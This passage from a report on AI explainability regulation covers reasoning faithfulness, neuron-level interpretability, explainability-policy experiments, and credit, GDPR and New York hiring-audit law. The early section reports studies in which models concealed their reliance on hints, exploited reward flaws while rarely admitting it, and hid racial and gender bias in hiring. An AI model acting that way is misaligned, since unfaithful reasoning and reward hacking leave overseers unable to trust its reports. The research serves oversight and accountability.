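3. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably caused the switch.
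4. They checked whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

The basic score is a simple fraction, which they corrected for answers that would have changed by chance:

Faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning admits using the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

When a hint changed their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most cases, they gave other reasons instead. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a planted flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

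An experiment on hiring found the same problem as these tests with trivia and science questions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had several leading models decide which candidates to interview. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by race and gender by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models could also infer race or gender from clues such as the name of a college, and nothing in their written reasoning revealed the bias.

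Those models are now old, and newer ones may describe their reasons more honestly in some situations. But developers are worried that models need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the text can catch a problem. It is related to faithfulness but isn't the same, because a text can omit half of a model's reasons and still show that the model is planning to cheat.

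This kind of explanation is poorly suited to hiring. A model that has to multiply two long numbers may need its written steps to get the right answer, so those steps probably show how it got there. But a model can form an impression of a CV without writing any steps. It could rate a candidate as weak while reading the CV and then produce a respectable reason, much as a human recruiter might.

An employer can at least check the explanation. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so suppose the employer runs the tool 20 times on an applicant's original CV, and she makes the shortlist 4 times. It then changes only the name of her college and runs the tool another 20 times, and she makes the shortlist 15 times. If the written reason for rejecting her was always "limited leadership experience", that reason was at best incomplete. The employer can run this test without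 access to the model's internals. But the test can reveal only factors someone thinks to test, and passing it doesn't prove the stated reason is true.

### Looking inside the model

The other approach, mechanistic interpretability, examines the computation that produced the answer rather than what the model writes about itself. Researchers describe what they find in terms of neurons, features and circuits.

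A language model processes text in layers. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers that represents what it has worked out so far, and each layer adds to that list. A neuron is one of the small units that do the adding. It computes a single number *a*, its activation, from the text so far, and then adds

*a* × *w*

to the list, where *w* is a set of numbers that stays fixed after training. A neuron that responds to "led a team of six" might add something that stands for management experience. If *a* is negative, the neuron adds the opposite of *w*, so researchers often study the two signs, or "poles", of a neuron separately.

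For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

Researchers therefore turned to features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. They find features by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the neurons' activity as a longer list of simpler parts. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The drawback for a regulator is that the second network only approximates the model, so its features may not match what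 the model uses, which is also a weakness of post-hoc explanations of credit models.

A circuit is a chain of neurons or features that together produce a behaviour. In a hiring model, one neuron might detect a gap in someone's employment, another might associate such gaps with unreliability, and a third might make a low ranking more likely. A circuit like this would be a real explanation of the ranking, because a researcher could switch off one of the neurons and see whether the ranking changes.

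### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. The essay estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

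The essay's explanation is that neurons grow like branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result would think the neuron responded to unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained an old image model with modern design improvements, and the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

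Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses to include. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Anthropic published similar findings a month later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier studies had looked at what makes a neuron respond. Shone and Dunlap tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

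One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for two seemingly unrelated texts, one about a password-cracking program and one about a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the name "John". The program is called John the Ripper, and the other text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron never mentioned "John".

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons are related to the fact. This is encouraging for researchers, but it is a problem for explainability laws because a reader can understand every part of an explanation and still find it far too long.

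Other studies give an idea of the length. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. Keeping just the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer made the tested model's predictions only 2.9% worse by a standard measure. In a model with 40 such layers, that still leaves 12,800 neurons for each token, or more than 10 million for a CV of 800 tokens.

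This problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing an output back to the neurons that influenced it most, without training a second network. This means nobody has to examine every neuron, but someone must still decide how many to include in the explanation. A bank that uses SHAP to explain a credit model has the same problem when several factors contribute similar amounts.

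It is also unclear how well these results apply to the models employers are most likely to use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the large AI companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. A recruitment company can examine the neurons of an open model but not those of a closed model it rents access to, even though the open model may come with less documentation.

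### What a regulator could learn about one rejected applicant

Suppose a national authority investigates the tool that ranked the applicant 38th out of 40. The authority has her CV, the model's written reason for the ranking, and, with the AI Office's help, access to the model's internals.

| Question | Best available method | Could the authority get an answer today? |
|---|---|---|
| Did her college affect the ranking? | Change the college and run the tool many times | Yes |
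| Is the written reason false or incomplete? | Change factors that it leaves out | Sometimes |
| Is the written reason true and complete? | None | No |
| Does information about gender influence the model's decisions? | Find the neurons or patterns that represent gender and switch them off | Often, with full access |
| Did any other improper factor play a part? | None | No |
| Why exactly was she 38th and not 20th? | Circuit tracing | Only in fragments |

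Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence for the question about gender. They found the patterns that represented race and gender inside open models, neutralised them while the models were evaluating candidates, and reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every test. An authority could use the same technique to diagnose bias in a tool. If rankings change when the tool can no longer represent gender, gender was influencing them. If they don't change, the authority has learned much less, because it may have missed some of the model's representations of gender.

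Methods based on neurons can also give investigators leads. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained for the purpose. An authority that wants proof rather than leads should still test the model's decisions directly.

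A full explanation of a ranking may be a long way off. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand fully how models work, but has moved much of its attention to safety research that could be useful within about 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful about the long-term goal, but regulators writing rules for December 2027 would be unwise to assume that anyone will have reached it by then.

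The employer can still write an honest letter to the applicant. Article 86 will require it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer can say that it used a language model to rank the CVs, what it told the model to look for, whether a human checked the result, and which changes to her CV would have put her on the shortlist. It shouldn't present the model's written reasoning as the reason she was rejected. Where the GDPR applies, the employer must describe the procedure "actually applied", which nobody can yet do in full for the ranking itself.

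A safer design would use the language model only to read each CV and fill in a form with facts such as years of experience, qualifications and languages. A scorecard could then do the ranking. The authorities might still treat the model and scorecard as one high-risk system, and the scorecard might miss talents that don't fit on the form. But the applicant could see the form, so if the model had recorded two years of management experience instead of seven, she would know what to correct.

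## Do developers write better explanations when a policy requires them?

Developers include more information when someone enforces an explanation policy, but most of what they write is still too technical for the people who need it. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments with 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked or done research in data science or software engineering. The students had to explain an eye-disease screening tool to people such as nurses and patients. Most could run the explanation software, but few wrote explanations that a patient could use.

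### A hopeful experiment in 2024

The idea that better-written rules would help came partly from an earlier project, described in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett et al., FAccT 2024). Over ten weeks, the researchers studied whether policy and engineering people could agree on a clear, enforceable explainability policy. For seven of those weeks, a sociology undergraduate drafted a policy and a computer science undergraduate tried to comply with it, using models that predicted things like heart disease and loan defaults. The computer science student also looked for loopholes by building deliberately bad models and arguing that their explanations met the policy.

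The first drafts were too vague to follow. One required developers to state in plain language that an AI tool was present and what it generally did, and the engineering student didn't know what to write beyond saying that there was a model and naming it. The same draft required developers to indicate the "confidence" of each output. The next version required them to explain how they calculated confidence scores, but the engineers couldn't tell whether this meant the model's own confidence, its accuracy or a score from the explanation tool. The policy student then tried referring to "industry best practices", learned that there were no agreed ones, and dropped the subject.

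He also tried limiting explanations to three lines of 12-point type, to stop developers from overwhelming users with text. This left too little room to explain anything. After he removed the limit, the explanations became longer and easier to understand.

In the sixth week, an adviser suggested asking developers how they would make sure that users didn't misunderstand the output. The team realised that a SHAP chart or an accuracy figure can't answer this question, and that someone has to test the explanation on people. The draft from week seven named its purpose and audiences, required language at an eighth-grade reading level (roughly age 13 or 14), and asked for a concrete example of misuse. It still didn't require proof that the explanations worked.

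Nahar and colleagues concluded that practical regulation of AI is attainable. The project is good evidence that two beginners with expert advisers can improve a policy quickly. But the engineering student met the policy's author twice a week and could ask him what he meant, which developers can't do with a law.

### Six versions of one policy

In the first of the two later experiments, 124 students had only the written policy to guide them. They had to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that photographs a patient's eye and rates diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students received a trained model and had about eight hours to write a general explanation, such as a page for a handbook, and explanations of individual diagnoses.

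Each student received one of six policies at random. The short version was one sentence from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for plain-language documentation, the name of whoever is responsible for the system, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long version added a list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and how to report misuse. Each version came with one of two stated purposes, preserving people's dignity or helping humans work with AI, or no stated purpose. The policy was only guidance, but students had to assess their own compliance.

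The table shows eight of the nine requirements the researchers checked, with p-values for the differences between the six groups. A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the policy version had no effect, so a small p-value suggests that the version mattered.

| Requirement | Policy version | Compliance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system in general | Both | 64.5% | 0.4 |
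| Name who is responsible | Both | Almost none | 0.08 |
| Explain individual results, at least to an expert | Both | 68% | 0.76 |
| Make explanations clear and accessible | Both | 2% | 0.97 |
| Give evidence of accuracy | Long only | 82% | 0.6 |
| Describe limitations and possible misuse | Long only | Low | 0.05 |
| Describe how to reduce those risks | Long only | Low | 0.003 |
| Explain how to report problems | Long only | Low | 0.003 |

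The long policy clearly helped only with risk reduction and reporting, and most students ignored even those requirements. Repeating the demand for accessible language in more detail had no visible effect. The stated purpose did not significantly affect compliance.

Students mostly included what they already knew how to produce. Most (82%) gave evidence of accuracy, though more than half of those had the short policy, which didn't require it. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that most patients wouldn't understand, appeared in 79% of the explanations. Almost no students named the organisation responsible for the device, although this would have taken one line and was in the first sentence of every version.

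To explain individual diagnoses, 98% of students supplied a picture of the eye with highlighted pixels or regions. 63% made it with Anchors and 19% with LIME, the two methods the course had emphasised. Many gave no instructions for reading the picture. 80% said their individual explanations were for medical professionals and 45% said they were for patients. Over half aimed the same explanation at two or more audiences.

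The students also overrated their compliance. The researchers agreed with them more often when they admitted to breaking a requirement than when they claimed to have met it. *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), a short companion analysis of the same 124 students, found that 58% of those with the short policy claimed that their explanation was effective for its purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one. Tjaden suggests that the short policy gave students more freedom to pursue the purpose, or that the long list of requirements distracted them from it. Students who had to provide evidence of effectiveness may also have claimed it less often because they realized they had no evidence.

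The AI Act lets providers of hiring and credit tools assess their own compliance, so a developer who believes that a highlighted picture is a clear explanation will mark the clarity requirement as met.

### Grading for compliance

In the second experiment, the researchers graded 70 students on whether they complied with the policy. They also specified the readers this time, with a handbook for nurses and volunteers and a handout for patients.

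Compliance rose for most requirements, but no solution met the whole policy. Only 14 of the 70 students (20%) reported which personal data the device had used, and 33 (47.1%) gave a way to report misuse. Neither requirement is technically difficult. The device used only an eye image and the patient's age and gender, so a student could have met the first requirement in one sentence. These are also the easiest requirements to check, since a regulator can see at a glance whether the information is there.

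Checking whether a patient understands the explanation is much harder, and enforcement did little to make explanations easier for patients to understand. About 88% of solutions needed machine-learning expertise to understand. The students had learned which items the graders were looking for, and many supplied them without thinking much about the reader.

### How the explanations failed

Nahar and colleagues sorted the problems into four failure modes, and many explanations had more than one.

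Some explanations were technically wrong or impossible to interpret. One student ran SHAP on the image but printed the values for only the top row of pixels, as a list of numbers. More training in the tools would probably prevent such mistakes.

Writing for other developers was the most common failure, and it accounts for the 88%. Nahar and colleagues compare these students to inexperienced writers, who write what they need to know instead of what the reader needs. Some students also thought writing for laypeople wasn't their job. One argued that engineers "should be spending more time working on actual systems" than on documentation.

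Many patient handouts also relied on medical jargon. Terms such as "microaneurysms" can remain even after a developer removes every reference to neural networks. The researchers accepted such terms in the nurses' handbook, and enforcement had no significant effect on how often the terms appeared in the handouts.

66% of students described the model without connecting it to what people would do with the result. For example, some handbooks included a table showing that the model was less accurate for certain groups but didn't tell nurses to be more careful with those patients. Few handouts told patients what to do next.

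Missing context was the only failure that became significantly less common with enforcement, especially in the handbooks. This is because the policy required students to describe possible harms, ways to reduce them and a route for complaints, so even those who only wanted the marks had to think about the clinic as well as the model. A student can, however, believe they have met a requirement to use clear language without revising their explanation.

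### A poor handout and a good one

A typical poor explanation in the study showed an eye divided into highlighted segments, captioned as indicating the "features most significant for the model's decision". A data scientist could use this to check whether the model relied on the retina or on a smudge on the lens, but a patient wouldn't learn whether the highlighted areas were diseased, how serious the result was, or whether to see a doctor.

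The few good handouts stated the result clearly, described what the pictures showed, and answered the question "what does this mean for me". An invented example in that style would be:

"The device found signs of moderate eye damage from diabetes (2 on a scale from 0 to 4). It can make mistakes, so an eye doctor needs to check this result. Please book an appointment even if your sight seems normal. The device used a photo of your eye, your age and your gender."

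This contains less information about the model than the highlighted picture does, and it may not count as an explanation of why the device chose 2 rather than 1. That is probably fine for a patient at a screening. Someone refused a loan needs the reasons more, because they may want to dispute them, so a bank couldn't just copy this approach.

The good handbooks explained the model's errors to nurses in clinical terms. Suppose the device examines 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and it misses 8 of them and wrongly flags 45 healthy people. A nurse given those numbers would know not to dismiss a patient's symptoms because the device found nothing. A kappa score of 0.8 describes similar performance but doesn't show the nurse which mistakes to expect.

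### Would working developers do better?

Professional developers would usually know more about their product's field than these students did and have more than eight hours to work. Many could also ask a doctor, a designer or a lawyer for help, while the students had no access to medical experts and no training in how clinicians talk to patients. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a policy without this support could be seen as bound to fail, since established regulation of aviation and medical devices relies on layers of experts and consultants.

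In other ways the students had it easier. They had just completed 160 minutes of lectures and an 80-minute lab on explainability and transparency, and their reading covered the needs of different users. Many working developers have had no such training. The students also had no sales deadline and no employer who might prefer a vague explanation.

The results therefore seem less relevant to a large medical-device company than to a small firm selling a CV-ranking tool, where the person who built the model may also write the instructions for employers. A bank's refusal letters are somewhere in between, because lawyers and compliance staff will probably edit the text but depend on developers to tell them what the model did.

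The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparison among the six policies. The graded students came from a different cohort and had been told who their readers were, so either difference may explain some of the improvement attributed to enforcement. The failure to write for patients is a more convincing finding because it persisted even when the instructions named patients as the readers.

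The findings have two other weaknesses. Some students in the first experiment compared their policies with each other, which may have hidden a real effect of the wording. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves rather than testing them on nurses and patients. They had interviewed patients, medical professionals and regulators beforehand, but they admit their expertise may have made them harsher than ordinary users. Harsher judging is unlikely to explain a compliance rate of 2% on clear and accessible language, though a test with real patients might have found more than three descriptions that most people could follow.

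### Tools and training

A writing tool may help with the wording. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) describe one they built by combining a language model with a guideline on what makes a good explanation. They based the guideline on published research, three interviews and a survey in which people rated 43 possible features of an explanation from −3 to +3. Features with a median rating of 2 or higher went into the guideline, and those with a median of −2 or lower became things to avoid. The developer supplies the facts, the tool drafts an explanation and checks it against the guideline, and the developer revises it.

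Six practitioners wrote explanations with and without the tool, in response to real questions from software users. They were 24.4% faster on average when they used it, but this could be chance because there were so few writers. Seventeen other people then made a total of 204 pairwise comparisons of the explanations and were significantly more satisfied with the ones written with the tool (p = 0.003).

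The trial used explanations of ordinary software and didn't test whether any of them would meet a legal duty. Satisfaction is also a risky measure. Obaidi and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes preferred a language model's answers to programming questions because they were well written, even though many contained errors. A bank could use such a tool to turn a list of SHAP values into a pleasant letter, but the letter would be no more faithful to the model than the list was. The tool reduces this danger by having the developer supply the facts, which works only if the developer knows them.

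Nahar and colleagues propose training that more directly addresses developers' failure to imagine a reader. Developers would write for one specific person, such as a newly diagnosed patient, then get criticism and revise. They could visit a clinic or interview the people who will use the system. They could also try their explanations on an actor playing a patient, as medical students do, or at least on a chatbot. The researchers haven't tested these ideas.

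Regulators could try something similar without waiting for better training, by requiring evidence from readers instead of a promise of clear language. A lender could show its refusal letter to 30 people from outside the company and ask them what counted against the applicant and what the applicant should check. If only 12 could answer, the lender would have to rewrite the letter. The long policy in the first experiment required evidence that the documentation was effective, but it let students decide what counted as evidence, and few recognised that they might need a study with users. A rule that specified the questions and the pass mark would be harder to satisfy with a confident self-assessment.

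## What have older explanation and disclosure laws changed in practice?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, but there is evidence from three older laws. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, people in the EU have been able to ask about the logic of automated decisions under the GDPR since 2018, and New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. The American requirement has probably influenced how lenders build models. People who used the GDPR mostly got vague letters, though Germany's largest credit agency did replace its score. In New York, few employers published an audit, and nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law.

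### American lenders and their reasons

A lender that has to explain its refusals can keep using scorecards, restrict a more complicated model so that the reasons drawn from it make sense, or build whatever model predicts best and add a tool that explains its decisions. There is some evidence on each approach.

Scorecards suit the law well because a lender can read the reasons off the points. But lenders had other grounds for using them, since Fair Isaac was already selling scorecards in the late 1950s. The law also hasn't stopped lenders from moving to machine learning. In 2021, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* called it a viable challenger to traditional credit models and said its use in underwriting and pricing had become more widespread. Some of the paper's authors worked for the lender Discover or for companies that sell machine-learning software, so they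 had an interest in that conclusion. The duty to give reasons may still have slowed the change, but so may cost, habit and banking supervisors.

Lenders can also restrict a model with a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input increases. Without one, a model trained on noisy data might rate someone who uses 55% of their credit limit as riskier than an otherwise identical person who uses 60%. An applicant told that their credit use was too high could then pay off some debt and get a worse score. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), which tests such constraints on synthetic data, justifies them on the grounds that they stop a score from penalising borrowers for reducing their exposure and keep the reasons for a refusal coherent.

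A constraint on income would also rule out the model in the earlier example that rated an applicant as riskier after a raise. The applicant could then trust the direction of the advice, but not that a particular raise would be enough. A constrained model can still be unfair. Its predicted risk could rise with every change of address, as the lender intended, and still be wrong much more often for one ethnic group than for another.

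It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the law. Nair and colleagues discuss monotonicity as part of their method for explaining refusals, which suggests a connection. But lenders also like the constraint because a model that contradicts common sense is hard to defend to its validators. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) points out that three popular programs for building gradient-boosted models offer the constraint, yet nobody had systematically measured across several datasets how much accuracy credit models lose by using it. Lenders could measure the loss on their own data, but a regulator had little to compare their claims with.

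### Testing the explanation tools

Companies now sell tools that explain and check lenders' models. The most thorough public test of these tools is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023, first published in 2022). FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology, ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school.

The team built a range of credit models, from simple to complex, and applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) as well as several open-source ones. It examined two things in particular:

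- **Fidelity.** Do the factors that a tool names really matter to the model?
- **Consistency.** Do different tools give the same information when they answer the same question about the same model?

Some tools could reliably identify important factors, even in complex models, but no tool was best for every legal task. To comply, a lender therefore has to test even a well-known product on its own model, for the particular duty it wants to meet.

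FinRegLab built the models for the study, so the results show what the tools can do, not what applicants receive. Lenders don't have to publish what type of model they use, and there is little recent public evidence on it. Applicants also can't tell whether the reasons in a letter are true. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* explains that the duty to disclose the actual reasons is partly meant to discourage discrimination. A lender free to give any reason could refuse someone over a protected characteristic and cite a harmless reason instead.

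The best evidence that the law has influenced technical work is that Nair and colleagues, and later Sudjianto and Burakov, designed methods specifically to find the principal reasons for a refusal. There seems to be little reason to do this work if lenders didn't have to send the letters. In its 2023 policy findings, FinRegLab argued that moving to machine learning could be a chance to fix long-standing problems with older credit models and the compliance rules around them.

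### What people got when they used the GDPR

In the most useful test of the GDPR right, customers simply asked. For *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe and colleagues, 2022), volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden wrote to 26 insurers between December 2018 and May 2021. Each asked their own home insurer how it had calculated their premium and referred to the relevant GDPR article. The insurers didn't know that they were part of a study. Counting from the researchers' coding of the replies gives:

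| Reply | Insurers |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A reply that named no pricing factor | 3 |
| Pricing factors, but not how any of them affected the price | 17 |
| An explanation of how at least one factor affected the price | 4 |

Only about 15% of the insurers explained how anything worked. In one of the better replies, an insurer told the customer that homes in areas with few burglaries get a lower price. Two Danish insurers disclosed the exact price reductions they had applied, though one of them didn't describe the logic. A Swedish insurer, by contrast, wrote that it used all the data it had access to, gave a few examples, and refused to disclose its formula. Insurers took between two hours and two and a half months to reply.

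Several insurers denied that the right applied. One Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another said that an employee made the final decision. The insurers may have been correct, since a home insurance premium may not be the kind of decision that the GDPR right covers. The results therefore show what a fairly well-informed customer could expect to receive, not that 22 insurers broke the law. The sample was small, and most of the volunteers were colleagues or acquaintances of the researchers.

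Technology probably didn't prevent the insurers from explaining their premiums. They made little use of AI at the time, and many premiums came from a tariff, basically a table of prices and discounts. A company that can look up its own discount for a good lock can tell a customer about it. Most of the insurers either didn't want to explain or had never prepared an answer.

Regulators had a similar impression. *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) surveyed data protection authorities in 21 European countries. Only ten answered whether companies typically describe how their algorithms work when someone asks, and seven of those said no. Yet 69% of the authorities that gave an opinion considered such a description essential. These were officials' impressions rather than a count of companies' actual replies, but it is a bad sign for enforcement that half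 of the authorities couldn't answer.

Only two authorities mentioned a complaint about this right, and the complaint in Malta was from before the GDPR. In the other, a Spaniard who had been refused a credit card said the company's answer was incomplete, and the authority agreed. Custers and Heijne also found that companies in about half of the countries had cited trade secrets or intellectual property when people complained about access to their data.

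Given the insurers' replies, satisfaction is unlikely to explain the low number of complaints. People may not know they have this right, or may not think using it is worth the trouble. An Austrian who complained about a credit agency in December 2018 waited until May 2025 for a court to rule that the agency's explanation was inadequate, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

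All the requests and survey answers predate the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which made the right much clearer. The same requests might get better replies today.

The GDPR changed what companies write. Two of the Danish insurers attached personal-data policies of 10 and 20 pages to their replies. But an insurer can write such a policy without changing its pricing model, and nothing in the replies suggests that any of the 26 insurers had changed a model to make it easier to explain.

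### A credit agency that changed its score

The clearest case of a company changing a model is SCHUFA, a German credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people and lost at the EU's highest court in 2023. According to Blasek (2025), SCHUFA's old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores. The new score, which runs from 100 to 999, is the sum of points for twelve criteria. People can look up their data and calculate the score themselves.

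Consumers and companies now also see the same score. According to the trade association BIIA, SCHUFA previously gave consumers a "basic score" that it didn't show to businesses. Someone could therefore get their score and still not know what their bank had seen. BIIA also reports that about two-thirds of SCHUFA's largest customers had agreed to switch to the new system.

SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, ruled out complex AI because it would mean a further "loss of explainability", according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*. The agency kept logistic regression, a fairly simple, standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an event such as a default. It reduced the number of inputs, which had been so large that outsiders couldn't follow the method.

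The GDPR is a likely cause of this change, but not the only one. Blasek notes that SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before the EU judgment, and credits a 2018 report by a German expert council on consumer affairs. But the case had reached the EU court in 2021, so SCHUFA already knew that its scoring was being challenged in court when the campaign began. Bad publicity probably mattered too.

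The reform also made it harder for SCHUFA to keep its older scores secret. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that judges saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to withhold a detailed explanation of an old score when it had already promised full transparency for the new one. Other companies may conclude that voluntary disclosure can be used against them.

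People may be dissatisfied with a credit score even when they can calculate it themselves. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints from March to May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts was upset to score only 695. Others asked why their rating had fallen and received only general information. Another man could correct the recorded age of his address only by paying for an official certificate. The federation selected especially striking cases, so the examples don't show how common such problems are.

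Some of the complaints are a good sign for the new score. People objected that they lost points for switching providers, for moving home, or for not having had a credit card for 15 years, and they could object because they knew the criteria. Under the old system, someone might have lost points for moving and never found out. Although the explanation didn't persuade them that the score was fair, it gave them something specific to contest, which is what the EU court said an explanation is for.

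### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tools and which qualifications and characteristics they assess, but the law doesn't require employers to explain decisions.

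The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 25% of women, the ratio for women is 25 ÷ 40, or 0.625. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.625 complies by publishing it.

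Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. For example, two employers might use the same CV-scoring tool and give its score 40% of the weight. The law would apply to the one that gives an interview and a test 30% each, but not to the one that gives the interview 45% and the test 15%, and job seekers can't see these weights.

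*Null Compliance* (2024) examined compliance a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

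The researchers found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but nobody can know how many of those employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have sent the notice by email instead, have hidden the audit somewhere on its website, or be withholding it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because some of these cases are violations and others are legal, but they all look the same from outside.

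The researchers also contacted the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them, or chosen not to use them, for jobs in New York City. That is a change in practice, although the law was presumably meant to make the tools fairer rather than to keep employers from using them in the city.

The published audits may give too favorable a picture. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

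It can be rational for an employer to hide a bad audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and plaintiffs could use a published ratio of 0.625 as evidence. A law that requires publication without protecting those who publish gives employers with biased tools the strongest reason to withhold their results.

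None of the audits that did appear contained enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Employers could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and 20% of the ratios were missing for that reason, mostly for indigenous groups. More audits appeared later, but still very few for a city with so many employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public one they could find by November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

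### The city looked and found one problem

Better enforcement might have revealed some of the missing audits. But the city's consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints, and job seekers who don't know that a tool rejected them wouldn't know to complain. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication.

The New York State Comptroller audited how the responsible city agency enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls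 never reached the agency.

The agency had a workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office. Both problems are easy to fix, and the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would help most, because a reviewer who reads only websites can't see how much weight an employer gives a score.

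Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and it also prohibits using AI in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer there can't comply just by reporting a bad result.

### Why the results differ

| | US credit law | GDPR | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific is the duty? | Specific principal reasons | "Meaningful information", undefined by a court until 2025 | Exact statistics, but vague coverage |
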